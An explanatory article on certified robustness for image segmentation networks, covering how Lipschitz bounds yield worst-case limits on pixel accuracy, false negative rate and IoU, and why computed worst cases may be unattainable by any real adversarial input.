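# Certified worst-case bounds in image segmentation and the attacks that can reach them

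## Segmentation, attacks and robustness certificates

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label to every pixel of an image. Driving systems use it to separate road from pavement and pedestrians, and endoscopy assistants use it to mark polyps, growths on the lining of the bowel that a doctor may want to remove. Neural networks do the labelling, and a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can ruin their output even when a person sees no difference. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change of a stated size can push the model's performance below a given level. Certificates tend to be pessimistic, so the guaranteed level may be lower than any attack could push it.

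### From class scores to a mask

For each pixel, the network computes one score per class and assigns the class with the highest score. If the scores at a pixel are 2.1 for road, 1.8 for pavement and 0.3 for pedestrian, the label is road. The margin is the difference between the two highest scores, here 0.3. The mask shows only labels, so a road pixel with a margin of 0.3 looks the same as one with a margin of 3, although the first is much easier to flip. In a street scene of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the network labels more than a million pixels this way.

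To see how researchers score a mask, take a frame of four rows by five columns in which four pixels (P) are polyp and the other sixteen are background:

```
true mask        predicted mask
. . . . .        . . . . .
. P P . .        . P P P .
. P P . .        . P . . .
. . . . .        . . . . .
```

The network found three of the four polyp pixels (true positives, TP), missed one (a false negative, FN) and marked one background pixel as polyp (a false positive, FP). The remaining fifteen pixels are true negatives (TN). Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels with the right label. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the true and predicted regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of true polyp pixels the network missed.

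| Measure | Formula | This mask | A mask with no polyp at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | (TP + TN) / all pixels | 18/20 = 90% | 16/20 = 80% |
| IoU of the polyp class | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 3/5 = 60% | 0/4 = 0% |
| FNR | FN / (TP + FN) | 1/4 = 25% | 4/4 = 100% |

As the last column shows, a network that labels everything background finds nothing but still scores 80% pixel accuracy. *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) makes the same point with a class that fills over 90% of the image, and *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, warns against using accuracy when classes differ greatly in size. With many classes, the usual remedy is to average the IoU over the classes (mean IoU).

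How much performance a network loses to a robustness constraint depends on the measure. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of one network on Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes, one with a built-in limit on how fast its output can change with its input and one without. The version with the limit scored 2.34 points lower on pixel accuracy (92.07% against 94.41%) and 12.75 points lower on mean IoU (51.80 against 64.55).

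A certificate does not rule out errors that its measure fails to capture. On the small frame above, a model could miss the entire polyp even with a proof that its accuracy never falls below 80%.

### Attacks search, certificates prove

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that someone adds to an image to make the model err. The usual measure of its size here is the Euclidean norm, written ℓ2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values.

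‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

The ℓ2 ball of radius ε around an image is the set of all images whose ℓ2 distance from it is at most ε. The number ε is the attacker's budget for the whole image, shared across all its pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of 0.1 to a single value, or of 0.01 to each of a hundred values.

The threat model is the stated set of changes that the attacker may make, together with what the attacker is assumed to know. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters, sees the clean image and may pick any point in the ball. A real attacker may not have this much knowledge or freedom.

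An attack searches the ball by trying perturbations, typically following the direction in which the network's output gets worse fastest, and keeps the most damaging one it finds. A damaging image is conclusive because anyone can check it, but a failed search proves little, since a better one might have succeeded. This is why *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes empirical defences, which often work in practice but may fail against a more sophisticated attack, from certified defences, which come with a proof that the ball contains no adversarial example.

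A certificate is a claim about every image in the ball, including those no search will ever test. For a single prediction, a certificate for image x at radius r guarantees that every image within distance r of x gets the same label as x. Three kinds of method are commonly used to obtain certificates. Formal verifiers analyse the network layer by layer. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Lipschitz methods, which Massena and colleagues use, rely on a known limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes.

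### Sound but not complete

A certificate is sound if it never certifies a prediction that an attack within the threat model can change. It is complete if it also certifies every prediction that no such attack can change. Practical certificates aim for soundness and give up completeness, so a missing certificate "does not necessarily imply vulnerability", as Zargarbashi and colleagues write.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism for image classifiers, which give one label to the whole image. It depends on the largest lead that any wrong class can gain over the right class anywhere in the ball. If this lead is negative, the right class always wins and the image is robust. The exact value is usually too hard to compute, so an incomplete verifier replaces the true set of reachable outputs with a larger, simpler set and finds the largest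 lead there, which is at least as large as the true one.

Suppose the true value is −0.4. A verifier that computes −0.1 certifies the image, but a cruder one that computes +0.2 does not, even though the image is the same. A verifier cannot certify an image that isn't robust, because whenever the computed value is below zero, the true value is too.

Papers use conflicting terms for these mistakes. Maleki and colleagues call a robust image without a certificate a false negative. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) counts a violation as the positive event, so the same image is a false positive there, or a false alarm. Neither usage refers to the FNR of a segmentation mask.

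The main obstacle to complete verification is the computation it requires. Exact verification is NP-complete, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes, and the worst-case running time of complete methods grows exponentially with network size. Segmentation networks are large, and according to Massena and colleagues, even the most prestigious verification competitions include only simple ones with fewer than a million parameters. Incomplete verifiers are practical to run, but they leave some inputs that *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) calls undetermined, meaning they have been neither proved robust nor shown to be vulnerable.

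A verification method that is mathematically sound can become unsound when implemented in software. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that some complete verifiers turned out to be unsound under floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use, and that an adversary could exploit this to fool them. Lai and colleagues similarly warn that some ways of building the layers of Lipschitz networks rely on iterative approximation, which may break the limit that the proof assumes.

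### The true worst case lies between two numbers

For segmentation the interesting quantity is rarely a single label. It is the lowest score that the whole mask can get. Massena and colleagues define the worst-case performance of a model on an image as the minimum, over all images in the ball, of a chosen measure such as pixel accuracy. This is the true worst case, and they state that computing it exactly is infeasible in practice. What researchers can compute lies on either side of it:

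**certified bound ≤ true worst case ≤ attack figure**

The right-hand inequality holds because the attack's image lies in the ball, so the minimum over the ball cannot exceed the value at that image. The certificate proves the left-hand inequality. The ordering applies to any measure where higher is better, provided the certified bound and the attack result are for the same model, images, norm and ε.

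Maleki and colleagues use the same ordering for the share of test images on which a classifier is robust. In their example on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the upper bound on that share was 48%. A cheap verifier certified 14% of the images and an expensive one 22%. Running the cheap one first and the expensive one only on what was left certified 36%. The network was the same throughout, and so was its true robustness. Only the proof got better. (They call the certified share "empirical robust accuracy", which is unfortunate, since most of the field, Massena and colleagues included, keeps "empirical" for results under attack.)

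The visible gap between the certified bound and the attack figure therefore has two parts. Certificate slack is the distance from the certified bound to the true worst case, and attack slack is the distance from there to the attack figure. Suppose an attack on the small polyp frame leaves 15 of the 20 pixels correct (75%), while a certificate guarantees at least 11 (55%). The visible gap is 20 percentage points. If the true worst case is 14 correct pixels (70%), the certificate slack is 15 points and the attack slack is 5. If it is 12 pixels (60%), the certificate slack is 5 points and the attack slack is 15.

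The two published figures are the same in both cases, but the cases call for different responses. With 14 pixels, the model is nearly as robust as the attack suggested, and the proof is loose. With 12, the model is considerably more fragile than the attack suggested.

For an error rate the order turns round, because higher is now worse:

**attack figure ≤ true worst case ≤ certified bound**

For the false negative rate (FNR), the certified bound is an upper limit. Massena and colleagues give an example from Kvasir-SEG, a set of endoscopy images with marked polyps. On one image their network had an FNR of 0.01, and they certified that no perturbation with a budget of 0.25 could raise it above 0.14. The true worst case is between 0.01 and 0.14, because the clean image lies in the ball and so counts as a very weak attack. They call their FNR bounds "lower" bounds, which is correct only if the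 bounds are read as limits on 1 − FNR, the share of polyp pixels found. Here that share cannot fall below 0.86.

We can also fix the damage and ask how large ε must be before accuracy can fall below, say, 70%. The certified budget is a lower bound on this ε, and the size of the smallest successful perturbation that an attack has found is an upper bound.

For the FNR example, Massena and colleagues show the true and predicted masks next to the output that attains the ceiling of 0.14, with the lost polyp pixels marked. They add that this worst case is "not necessarily feasible via an adversarial attack", so the ceiling may be higher than any attack can reach, but they consider it a useful tool for certification.

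### Two senses of "certification"

The answer depends partly on what "certification" means. So far it has meant a mathematical proof about a particular network, on a particular image, against perturbations within a particular ball. Engineers of aircraft, trains and cars use the word for an authority's approval of a system. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) adopts a standard definition, in which an outside body confirms in writing that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. Pagetti (2022), presenting the certification workgroup of DEEL, a research project on dependable and explainable learning, describes certification as evaluating an argument that a whole system, including its architecture, settings and means of mitigation, complies with the regulations. The paper by Massena and colleagues also came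 out of DEEL, so the project uses both senses.

Tambon and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no certification method in this regulatory sense existed for machine-learning software. Regulators have made progress since, but much of the work in aviation is still at the proposal stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its guidance in June 2026. EASA's (2026) paper for a conference of aviation authorities lists robustness testing as one part of AI assurance, along with requirements, data quality, performance monitoring and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. The paper also covers explainability, human oversight and ethics. A proven FNR ceiling of 0.14 could be submitted as evidence of robustness. The authority would still want to know whether an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25 resembles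 anything the system will encounter in service, and what happens to the patient or passenger when the network misses 14% of what it should have detected.

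## How a worst-case segmentation is computed from a Lipschitz bound

Massena and colleagues calculate the ceiling of 0.14 on the polyp image from the network's class scores, without searching for a damaging image. They take the scores for the clean image, bound how far any permitted perturbation can move them, and find the score change within that bound that harms the mask most.

Massena (2026) poses two questions from an attacker's point of view in *Fast Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, a set of slides on the method. The first is how far noise of norm 0.25 can lower pixel accuracy, and the second is how much noise it takes to lower accuracy by 30%. Both can be answered from a single list of numbers, one for each pixel, giving the least noise that could change that pixel's predicted class.

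### From a ball of images to a ball of scores

Write f(X) for the scores of all classes at all pixels of image X, strung together into one long vector. With three classes and an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, this vector has more than three million entries. The network is L-Lipschitz if, for any two images,

‖f(X̃) − f(X)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖X̃ − X‖₂

The number L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. An attacker with budget ε moves the image by at most ε, so the scores move by at most Lε. Let α be the movement of the scores, Y the true mask and h a measure for which higher is better, such as pixel accuracy. Then

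min over ‖X̃ − X‖₂ ≤ ε of h(f(X̃), Y) ≥ min over ‖α‖₂ ≤ Lε of h(f(X) + α, Y)

The inequality holds because every permitted image X̃ moves the output by α = f(X̃) − f(X), whose length is at most Lε, so the minimum on the right-hand side is taken over a set that includes every output the attacker can reach. The set may also include outputs the attacker cannot reach, but these can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

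The left-hand side is the true worst case and the right-hand side is the certified bound. The right-hand problem is easier to solve in practice because it no longer contains a neural network. After one pass through the network, f(X) is a fixed list of numbers, and the remaining problem is to find the small changes to those numbers that produce the worst segmentation.

### The price of one pixel

Take the road pixel from the first section, where road leads pavement by 0.3. Pavement can catch up if the road score falls, the pavement score rises, or both. Lowering the road score alone by 0.3 is a movement of length 0.3. Lowering it by 0.15 and raising the pavement score by 0.15 has length √(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21, and no other split is shorter. In general, closing a margin m takes a score movement of at least m/√2. The scores move at most L times as far as the image, so the image itself has to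 move by at least

R = m / (√2 · L)

This R is the pixel's certified radius. At exactly this distance the two scores could tie, and the calculation conservatively counts a tie as a loss.

When the measure compares the mask with the truth, m is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. A pixel that is wrong before the attack has a negative m, and its R is set to zero because the error needs no perturbation. Lai and colleagues use the same rule for image classifiers.

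A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless L is also known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit, plots the margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network's margin falls from 10.2 on the clean image to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

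### Filling the knapsack

An attacker who wants many wrong pixels has to pay for all of them out of one budget. The vector α consists of one short piece per pixel, and its squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of the pieces. Flipping pixel i takes a piece of length at least L·Rᵢ. A set of pixels can therefore flip together only if the sum of L²Rᵢ² over the set is at most L²ε², or, after cancelling L²,

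Σ Rᵢ² ≤ ε²

This step requires a Lipschitz constant for the whole output vector. If L only bounded each pixel's scores separately, the scores of every pixel could change by Lε at the same time, and these changes would not count toward a shared limit.

Finding the largest such set is a knapsack problem, in which each item has a weight and a value and the goal is to maximize the total value within a weight limit. Here the items are pixels, each with weight R² and a value of one wrong label, and the limit is ε². Knapsack problems can be hard, but this one is easy because all the values are equal. The solution is to add pixels from lightest to heaviest until the next one would exceed the limit. Any k pixels weigh at least as much as the k lightest, so no other selection can fit more pixels.

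Suppose an image has six pixels, one of them already misclassified, and the attacker has a budget of ε = 0.25. The capacity is then 0.25² = 0.0625.

| Pixel | R | R² | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (already wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0325 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0725 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.1125 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.3625 |

Pixels A, B and C fit within the budget, but adding D would bring the total to 0.0725, which exceeds it. At most three pixels can be wrong, so accuracy, which starts at 5/6 (83%), is certified to be at least 3/6 (50%). The bound would let D flip on its own because its R is below 0.25, but not in addition to B and C.

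The worst-case mask is the clean mask with B and C switched to their runner-up classes. For a given L, this mask solves the score problem exactly. Any slack in the certificate comes from the earlier step of replacing the outputs that real images produce with a ball of scores, and from any overestimate of L.

On a real image, the computation takes one pass through the network, a sort and a running sum. Massena and colleagues report about 0.1 seconds per street scene of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The method also works for other ℓp norms, with R^p in place of R² and a different constant in place of √2, as long as L is valid in that norm.

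### The budget that a given damage requires

The same table answers the reverse question. With the pixels sorted from cheapest to dearest, making k of them wrong takes a budget of at least

√(R₁² + R₂² + … + R_k²)

Making three pixels wrong requires a budget of 0.18, and making four wrong requires 0.27. If k of n pixels are wrong, accuracy is 1 − k/n, so it drops below a threshold γ only when k is greater than (1 − γ)n. For six pixels and γ = 60%, (1 − γ)n is 2.4, so the smallest possible k is 3 and the required budget is 0.18.

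Massena and colleagues print a count of γ times the number of pixels. This is correct if γ is the share of pixels that have to go wrong, but not if γ is the accuracy to fall below. In the example it would give 3.6, or four pixels after rounding up, and a required budget of 0.27. A user would then wrongly conclude that the bound rules out accuracy below 60% at a budget of 0.20. The mismatch grows with the threshold. At γ = 90%, the attacker needs to make just over 10% of the pixels wrong, while the printed count would be 90% of them.

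### False negatives and class IoU

For the false negative rate (FNR), the calculation applies the same sort to only the true polyp pixels. If at most N of the P polyp pixels can be wrong within the budget, the FNR cannot exceed N/P. The reverse question is simpler here because γ is already a share of errors, so the FNR exceeds γ only if more than γP polyp pixels are missed.

The IoU of a class is harder because an attacker can lower it in two ways. Let P be the number of pixels that truly belong to the class, a the number of those that the mask misses, and b the number of other pixels that the mask wrongly assigns to the class. Then

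IoU = (P − a) / (P + b)

Missing a class pixel lowers the numerator of the IoU, and adding a false positive raises the denominator. A miss lowers the IoU at least as much as a false positive does, but a false positive may need much less of the budget. Massena and colleagues therefore try each possible number of missed pixels, a. For each a, they misclassify the a class pixels that need the least budget, use the rest of the budget on the false positives that need the least, and record the IoU. The lowest IoU is the certified bound.

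The small polyp frame from the first section shows why both options must be considered. The network missed one of the four polyp pixels and labeled one background pixel as polyp. Suppose the three polyp pixels it found have R = 0.10, 0.22 and 0.30, the fifteen correctly labeled background pixels each have R = 0.07, and ε is again 0.25.

| Polyp pixels missed (a) | Share of the 0.0625 spent on them | False positives (b) | IoU |
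|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in the clean mask) | 0 | 13 | 3/17 = 18% |
| 2 | 0.0100 | 11 | 2/15 = 13% |
| 3 | 0.0584 | 1 | 1/5 = 20% |

The worst IoU is 13%, down from 60%, and occurs when the mask misses one more polyp pixel and adds ten false ones. The worst FNR is 75% and occurs in a different mask, where the whole budget goes to flipping two more polyp pixels. The worst pixel accuracy is 30%, down from 90%, and occurs in a third mask, where twelve background pixels flip and no more polyp pixels do. All three bounds hold for the same image and budget, but no single mask reaches all of them, so a mask is worst-case only for the chosen measure.

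For the IoU, making the model miss a pixel takes a perturbation of at least the class's lead over its best rival, divided by √2·L. Creating a false positive takes at least the lead of the pixel's current top class over the class in question, divided by √2·L. With three or more classes, the second figure can underestimate the perturbation needed, because the class may have to overtake several others and not only the leader. The bound is then more pessimistic but still sound.

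In the appendix that derives the IoU certificate, Massena and colleagues leave out the factor 1/(√2·L) and use the raw score difference as the minimum perturbation needed to change a pixel's label. With L = 1, this makes the minimum 1.41 times its correct value for each pixel, so the resulting lower bound on IoU is too high to be guaranteed. This may be only a write-up error, but anyone implementing the method from the printed formulas should restore the factor.

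Averaging the lower bounds on each class's IoU gives a lower bound on the mean IoU. This bound is valid but loose, because each class's bound is computed as if the attacker could use the entire budget on that class.

On Massena and colleagues' polyp image, the FNR version flipped correctly labelled polyp pixels, least robust first, until it had used up the budget of 0.25 and the FNR had risen from 0.01 to 0.14. If the polyp covered 10,000 of the 65,536 pixels in a 256 by 256 image, the calculation would have flipped about 1,300 pixels. Their root-mean-square R could be at most 0.007, so the network's output on those pixels must have been close to the decision threshold.

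An attack may not be able to produce this mask, because the calculation adjusts each pixel's scores independently and there may be no image that produces all the adjusted scores at once. The ceiling of 0.14 holds even if no attack can produce the mask.

### Stability, when nobody knows the right answer

Accuracy, FNR and IoU all require the true mask, which is available for a test set but not for a new patient. For deployment, Massena and colleagues instead certify stability, the share of pixels that keep their label from the clean prediction. The only change to the calculation is that m becomes the difference between the highest and second-highest scores, regardless of which class is correct. A misclassified pixel therefore lowers the score only if the attack changes its label.

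In the six-pixel example, suppose pixel A holds its wrong label with R = 0.30. The pixels whose labels are easiest to change are now B and C, with a total of 0.0325, and adding the next one would still exceed the limit. At most two labels can change, so stability is at least 4/6 (67%), although the accuracy floor is 50%. The two figures differ because pixel A keeps its wrong label, which counts as stable but not as accurate. Brau and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, noting that if a model is confidently wrong, a certificate guarantees only that it remains so for nearby inputs.

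The user can also choose which pixels to count. Massena and colleagues group adjacent pixels with the same label and compute the budget needed to change a given share of each group. On a street scene, they leave a group white if this budget is below 0.1, so the remaining colours show the objects whose labels are harder to change. On an endoscopy image, they compute the budget needed to change at least 90% of the pixels the network labelled as polyp. They also compute the worst "vanishing" mask at ε = 0.25, in which as many of these pixels as possible turn to background.

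### Building a network whose L is known

All these figures are only as good as the value of L. Most standard networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. The usual way round this is to multiply the constants of the layers:

L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K

For an ordinary network, this product is a valid bound but can be far too large. If one layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. A certificate based on the product would give every pixel a quarter of the radius that the true constant allows. In a deep network, this kind of looseness recurs across many layers.

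Lipschitz-constrained networks are designed to avoid most of the looseness in the product bound. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. An orthogonal layer's singular values all equal 1, so it preserves lengths unless it has to discard dimensions. Between linear layers, designers replace the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, with GroupSort, which preserves length because it only reorders values within small groups. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (Boissin, Mamalet et al., 2025) states that combining orthogonal layers with the version of GroupSort that sorts values in pairs makes the product bound tight.

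Training would normally push the weights away from orthogonality. Massena and colleagues prevent this with reparametrisation, in which the optimiser adjusts free parameters and a fixed formula turns them into weights that obey the constraint. Another option is to add a penalty to the training loss, but Brau and colleagues point out that this only brings the layers close to orthogonal and so does not guarantee the strict limit.

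Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, who build an object detector in this way, describe one such formula. They first scale a weight matrix M so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeatedly replace it with

(3/2)·M − (1/2)·M·Mᵀ·M

Each step replaces every singular value σ with 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. Repeated steps take a value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999, while a value of 1 stays at 1. For convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights all over an image, making this matrix orthogonal is not quite enough to bring the Lipschitz constant down to 1, so a further correction factor is needed.

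The segmentation network is a version of DeepLabV3, whose dilated convolutions read pixels some distance apart to take in more of the scene. The orthogonal convolution built by Boissin and colleagues fully supports dilation, which many earlier ones did not. Where N branches of the network meet, Massena and colleagues divide the result by √N if the branches are stacked and by N if they are added, so that joining them does not raise L. They left out attention layers, the core of transformer models, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. As of 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

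L need not be 1, but the calculation has to use the correct value. Massena and colleagues multiply the outputs of their convolutions by a factor that keeps the signal from fading. Lébé and colleagues use the same factor in one version of their detector and note that it raises the network's Lipschitz constant. Their detector also keeps an overlapping pooling layer with a constant of 3, which triples the bound for everything that passes through it.

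An L that is too small is worse than one that is too large, because it invalidates the proof. Suppose the six-pixel certificate used L = 1 when the true constant was 1.2. The correct radii would be smaller by a factor of 1.2, four pixels would fit into the budget, and the accuracy floor would be 33%, not 50%. Brau and colleagues warn that this can happen in practice. The power method, a common way to estimate the largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. They also describe an audit of a published certifier that, because of its flaws, certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that radius.

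### What the constraint costs

Training takes only modestly longer if the batches are large. Boissin and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 10% on the ImageNet photo dataset. Massena and colleagues found that with batches of 30 images, training took 2.36 times as long as for an unconstrained network. With batches of 100, it took only 1.09 times as long, because the constrained network recomputes its weights once per update, regardless of batch size.

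The loss in clean performance is larger, and its source is less obvious. Dividing every score by the same number changes no label, and it divides the margins and L alike, so the radii don't change either. Any classifier with a finite L can therefore be scaled down to L = 1 without losing accuracy. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Pay attention to your loss* that limiting L does not in itself reduce what a network can classify. The difficulty is getting the labels right and having large margins at the same time. Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks have limited capacity, which makes it hard to achieve large margins across the training data.

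The balance between the two depends on a setting of the training loss called the temperature, τ. Massena and colleagues multiply the scores by τ before computing the standard cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the force with which training pushes to widen a margin m is then proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(τm))

For a pixel with a margin of 0.3, this is 0.18 at τ = 5 but only 0.002 at τ = 20. At the higher setting, training all but ignores a pixel once it is narrowly right, and concentrates on those that are still wrong. The result is a more accurate network with thinner margins. (Brau and colleagues define temperature the other way up, as a number that divides the scores, so in their tutorial a higher temperature means more robustness and less accuracy.)

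Raising τ has much the same effect on training as allowing a larger L. This fits a result in *LiST* (2026), which studies how the Lipschitz constant affects the reliability of a network's confidence. In that study, a network with L = 1 was much less accurate than one with L = 32.

Massena and colleagues trained the constrained Cityscapes network with a mean IoU of 51.80 for accuracy, at a high temperature. Its decisions were too brittle to certify a meaningful pixel accuracy at any budget of interest. The certified figures therefore come from different networks, retrained at temperatures chosen to leave usable margins (τ = 20 for Cityscapes and τ = 5 for the polyp images). Since the retrained Cityscapes network gave up accuracy for margin, a useful certificate on Cityscapes probably requires giving up more accuracy than the 12.75 points by which the first network trailed the unconstrained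 one.

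## Why the computed worst case may have no input behind it

Computing a worst-case mask involves changing the class scores directly, so there may be no permitted image that produces that mask. Whether this loosens the bound depends on how the network maps inputs to outputs.

### Attainable outputs

A score vector is attainable if the network produces it for at least one permitted image. For an image X with d input values between 0 and 1, the attainable outputs form the set

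A = { f(X̃) : X̃ ∈ [0,1]^d and ‖X̃ − X‖₂ ≤ ε }

The certificate searches a different set, the output ball:

B = { f(X) + α : ‖α‖₂ ≤ Lε }

B contains A, but it may also contain many score vectors that no image produces. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their bound pessimistic, but they accept it because ignoring feasibility means the bound takes almost no computation.

A bound can be tight even if no input produces the score vector it was computed from. The mask depends only on which class scores highest at each pixel, and accuracy depends only on how many pixels are labeled correctly. Many different score vectors therefore give the same accuracy, and an input may produce one of the others. The bound is loose only if every attainable mask has higher accuracy than the bound.

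### Two pixels and one input

For example, a model might have one input number, x, and two output pixels. The clean value of x is 0. The model outputs one score for each pixel, its margin, and the pixel keeps its correct label as long as that margin is above zero.

m₁ = 1 + x/√2

m₂ = 1 − x/√2

If x changes by t, each margin changes by t/√2, so the output vector moves by √(t²/2 + t²/2) = |t|, and L is exactly 1. Each pixel has one score instead of two competing ones, so closing a margin of 1 takes a score change of 1, without the usual division by √2. Both pixels therefore have R = 1, and the knapsack rule allows one flip from ε = 1 and two from ε = √2.

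m₁ reaches zero only at x = −√2, and m₂ only at x = √2. No x flips both pixels, because the two margins always add up to 2. For ε from 1 to just below √2, the bound allows one flip, but no flip is possible. At ε = √2, the certified accuracy is 0%, while the true worst-case accuracy is 50% and stays there for any larger ε.

On a plane with m₁ and m₂ as axes, the output ball is a disc centred on (1, 1). The attainable outputs form a diagonal line through the centre, from rim to rim. The nearest point at which both pixels lose their labels is (0, 0), and the direction from the centre to that point is perpendicular to the line. A smaller L would neither help nor be valid, since the line already reaches the rim.

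Two small changes to the model leave L at 1 and the certificate unchanged. In the first variant, both margins equal 1 − x/√2, so they fall together. In the second, each pixel has its own input, and the margins are 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂.

| Budget | Flips the bound allows | Possible: margins move oppositely | Possible: margins fall together | Possible: separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
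| ε from 1 up to √2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ε of √2 or more | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

When each pixel has a separate input, the bound is exact at every budget because the attacker can use part of the budget on one pixel without affecting the others, as the knapsack calculation assumes. If two pixels share an input, the result depends on whether their margins move in the same direction. Margins that fall together both reach zero at a budget of √2, matching the bound, but margins that move in opposite directions never both reach zero.

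Even an exact certificate for each pixel would not be enough to determine whether any input reaches the computed worst case. In the opposing model, each pixel's exact radius is √2, so either pixel can flip at that budget, but the two radii alone don't establish whether a single input can flip both. Ruling out a joint flip requires a certificate that models the input the pixels share.

### Where the slack comes from

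Real segmentation networks combine these cases. The receptive field of an output pixel is the part of the image that can influence its scores. Two distant pixels may have receptive fields that don't overlap, as in the model with separate inputs. The scores of neighbouring pixels depend on nearly the same input values, and DeepLabV3 widens the overlap by gathering context at several scales. Massena and colleagues suggest that future certificates could use receptive fields to exclude some infeasible outputs.

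Shared inputs probably make some masks harder to produce than others. The worst-IoU mask on the small polyp frame changes one polyp pixel to background and ten background pixels to polyp, so close neighbours have to move in opposite directions. Erasing a patch of polyp requires neighbours to move in the same direction, which may be easier for an attacker.

Overestimating L also loosens the bound, in a simpler way. If the certificate uses an L that is c times larger than necessary, every R shrinks by a factor of c, so the certificate at budget ε is the one that the correct L would give at budget cε. If c = 1.5, the false negative rate (FNR) ceiling of 0.14 on the polyp image would hold up to a budget of 0.375 instead of 0.25.

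One reason the computed worst case can be an overestimate is that the Lipschitz constant L has to hold for every pair of images, including pairs that look nothing like the image in question. Suppose a pixel's margin is 1 on the clean image. As the attacker moves the input, the margin falls at a rate of 0.5 over the first unit of distance and at a rate of 1 after that. L must be 1 to cover the steeper rate, so the certified radius is 1, but the margin doesn't reach zero until a distance of 1.5.

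A local constant, valid only inside the ball, would help at small budgets. At a budget of 1, the local constant is 0.5 and the pixel is safe with a remaining margin of 0.5. At 1.25, the ball includes part of the steep stretch, so the local constant returns to 1 and the certificate fails, although the true remaining margin is still 0.25. So even a certificate that adapts to each image can become looser as the budget grows.

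Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which are designed to remove this slack. With two classes, the classifier's score equals the distance to the decision boundary, and the certificate equals the size of the smallest successful perturbation. The same approach doesn't remove the slack for whole masks. Multiplying both scores of the opposing model by √2 makes each equal to the distance to its own pixel's boundary. But the joint L rises to √2, both radii stay at 1, and the bound still allows for both pixels flipping at ε = √2.

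L may also exceed the network's own global constant, because the certificate uses the product of the layers' constants instead. Orthogonal layers keep this product close to the network's constant, but it can still be too large where branches meet. Dividing a sum of N branches by N gives a constant of 1 for the worst case, in which all branches respond to a perturbation in the same direction. If four branches always responded at right angles to one another, their average response would be at most half as long as the perturbation, and the correct constant for that step would be 0.5.

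Finally, the output ball does not account for the rule that input values must stay between 0 and 1. On a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, a budget of 0.25 spread evenly changes each of the 196,608 values by less than 0.0006, so the rule matters mainly where a value is already at 0 or 1 and can move only one way. Suppose a fifth of the values are at 0 or 1, and the most damaging perturbation would change every value by the same amount, up or down at random. About a tenth of the changes would be impossible, cutting the attack's effect on the scores by roughly 5%. That is small compared with the possible effect of shared inputs or a loose L, at least for budgets of this size.

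An experiment by Massena and colleagues suggests that the Lipschitz bound for a trained network has some slack. They ran randomised smoothing on one of their own Lipschitz networks, with photographs of cats and dogs and a budget of 0.1. The smoothing certificate was better than the Lipschitz one, but only with more than 1,000 noisy samples per image. The evidence is indirect because smoothing certifies a vote over noisy copies, which is a different predictor from the network itself.

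### Counting dimensions

Almost every score vector in the output ball cannot be reached by any input, though this alone does not prove that the worst case is unattainable. A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 3,145,728 input values, and with 19 classes the network turns them into 19,922,944 scores. An attacker can therefore reach a surface of at most 3.1 million dimensions in a space of 19.9 million. Such a surface has no volume in that space, just as an infinitely thin sheet of paper has no volume in a room.

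The score vectors that inputs can produce form a sheet with no thickness in the space of all score vectors, but this doesn't prove that any particular mask is unattainable. An attacker can produce a mask with any score vector in which the intended class scores highest at every pixel. Those vectors fill a whole region of the space, and the sheet can still pass through it.

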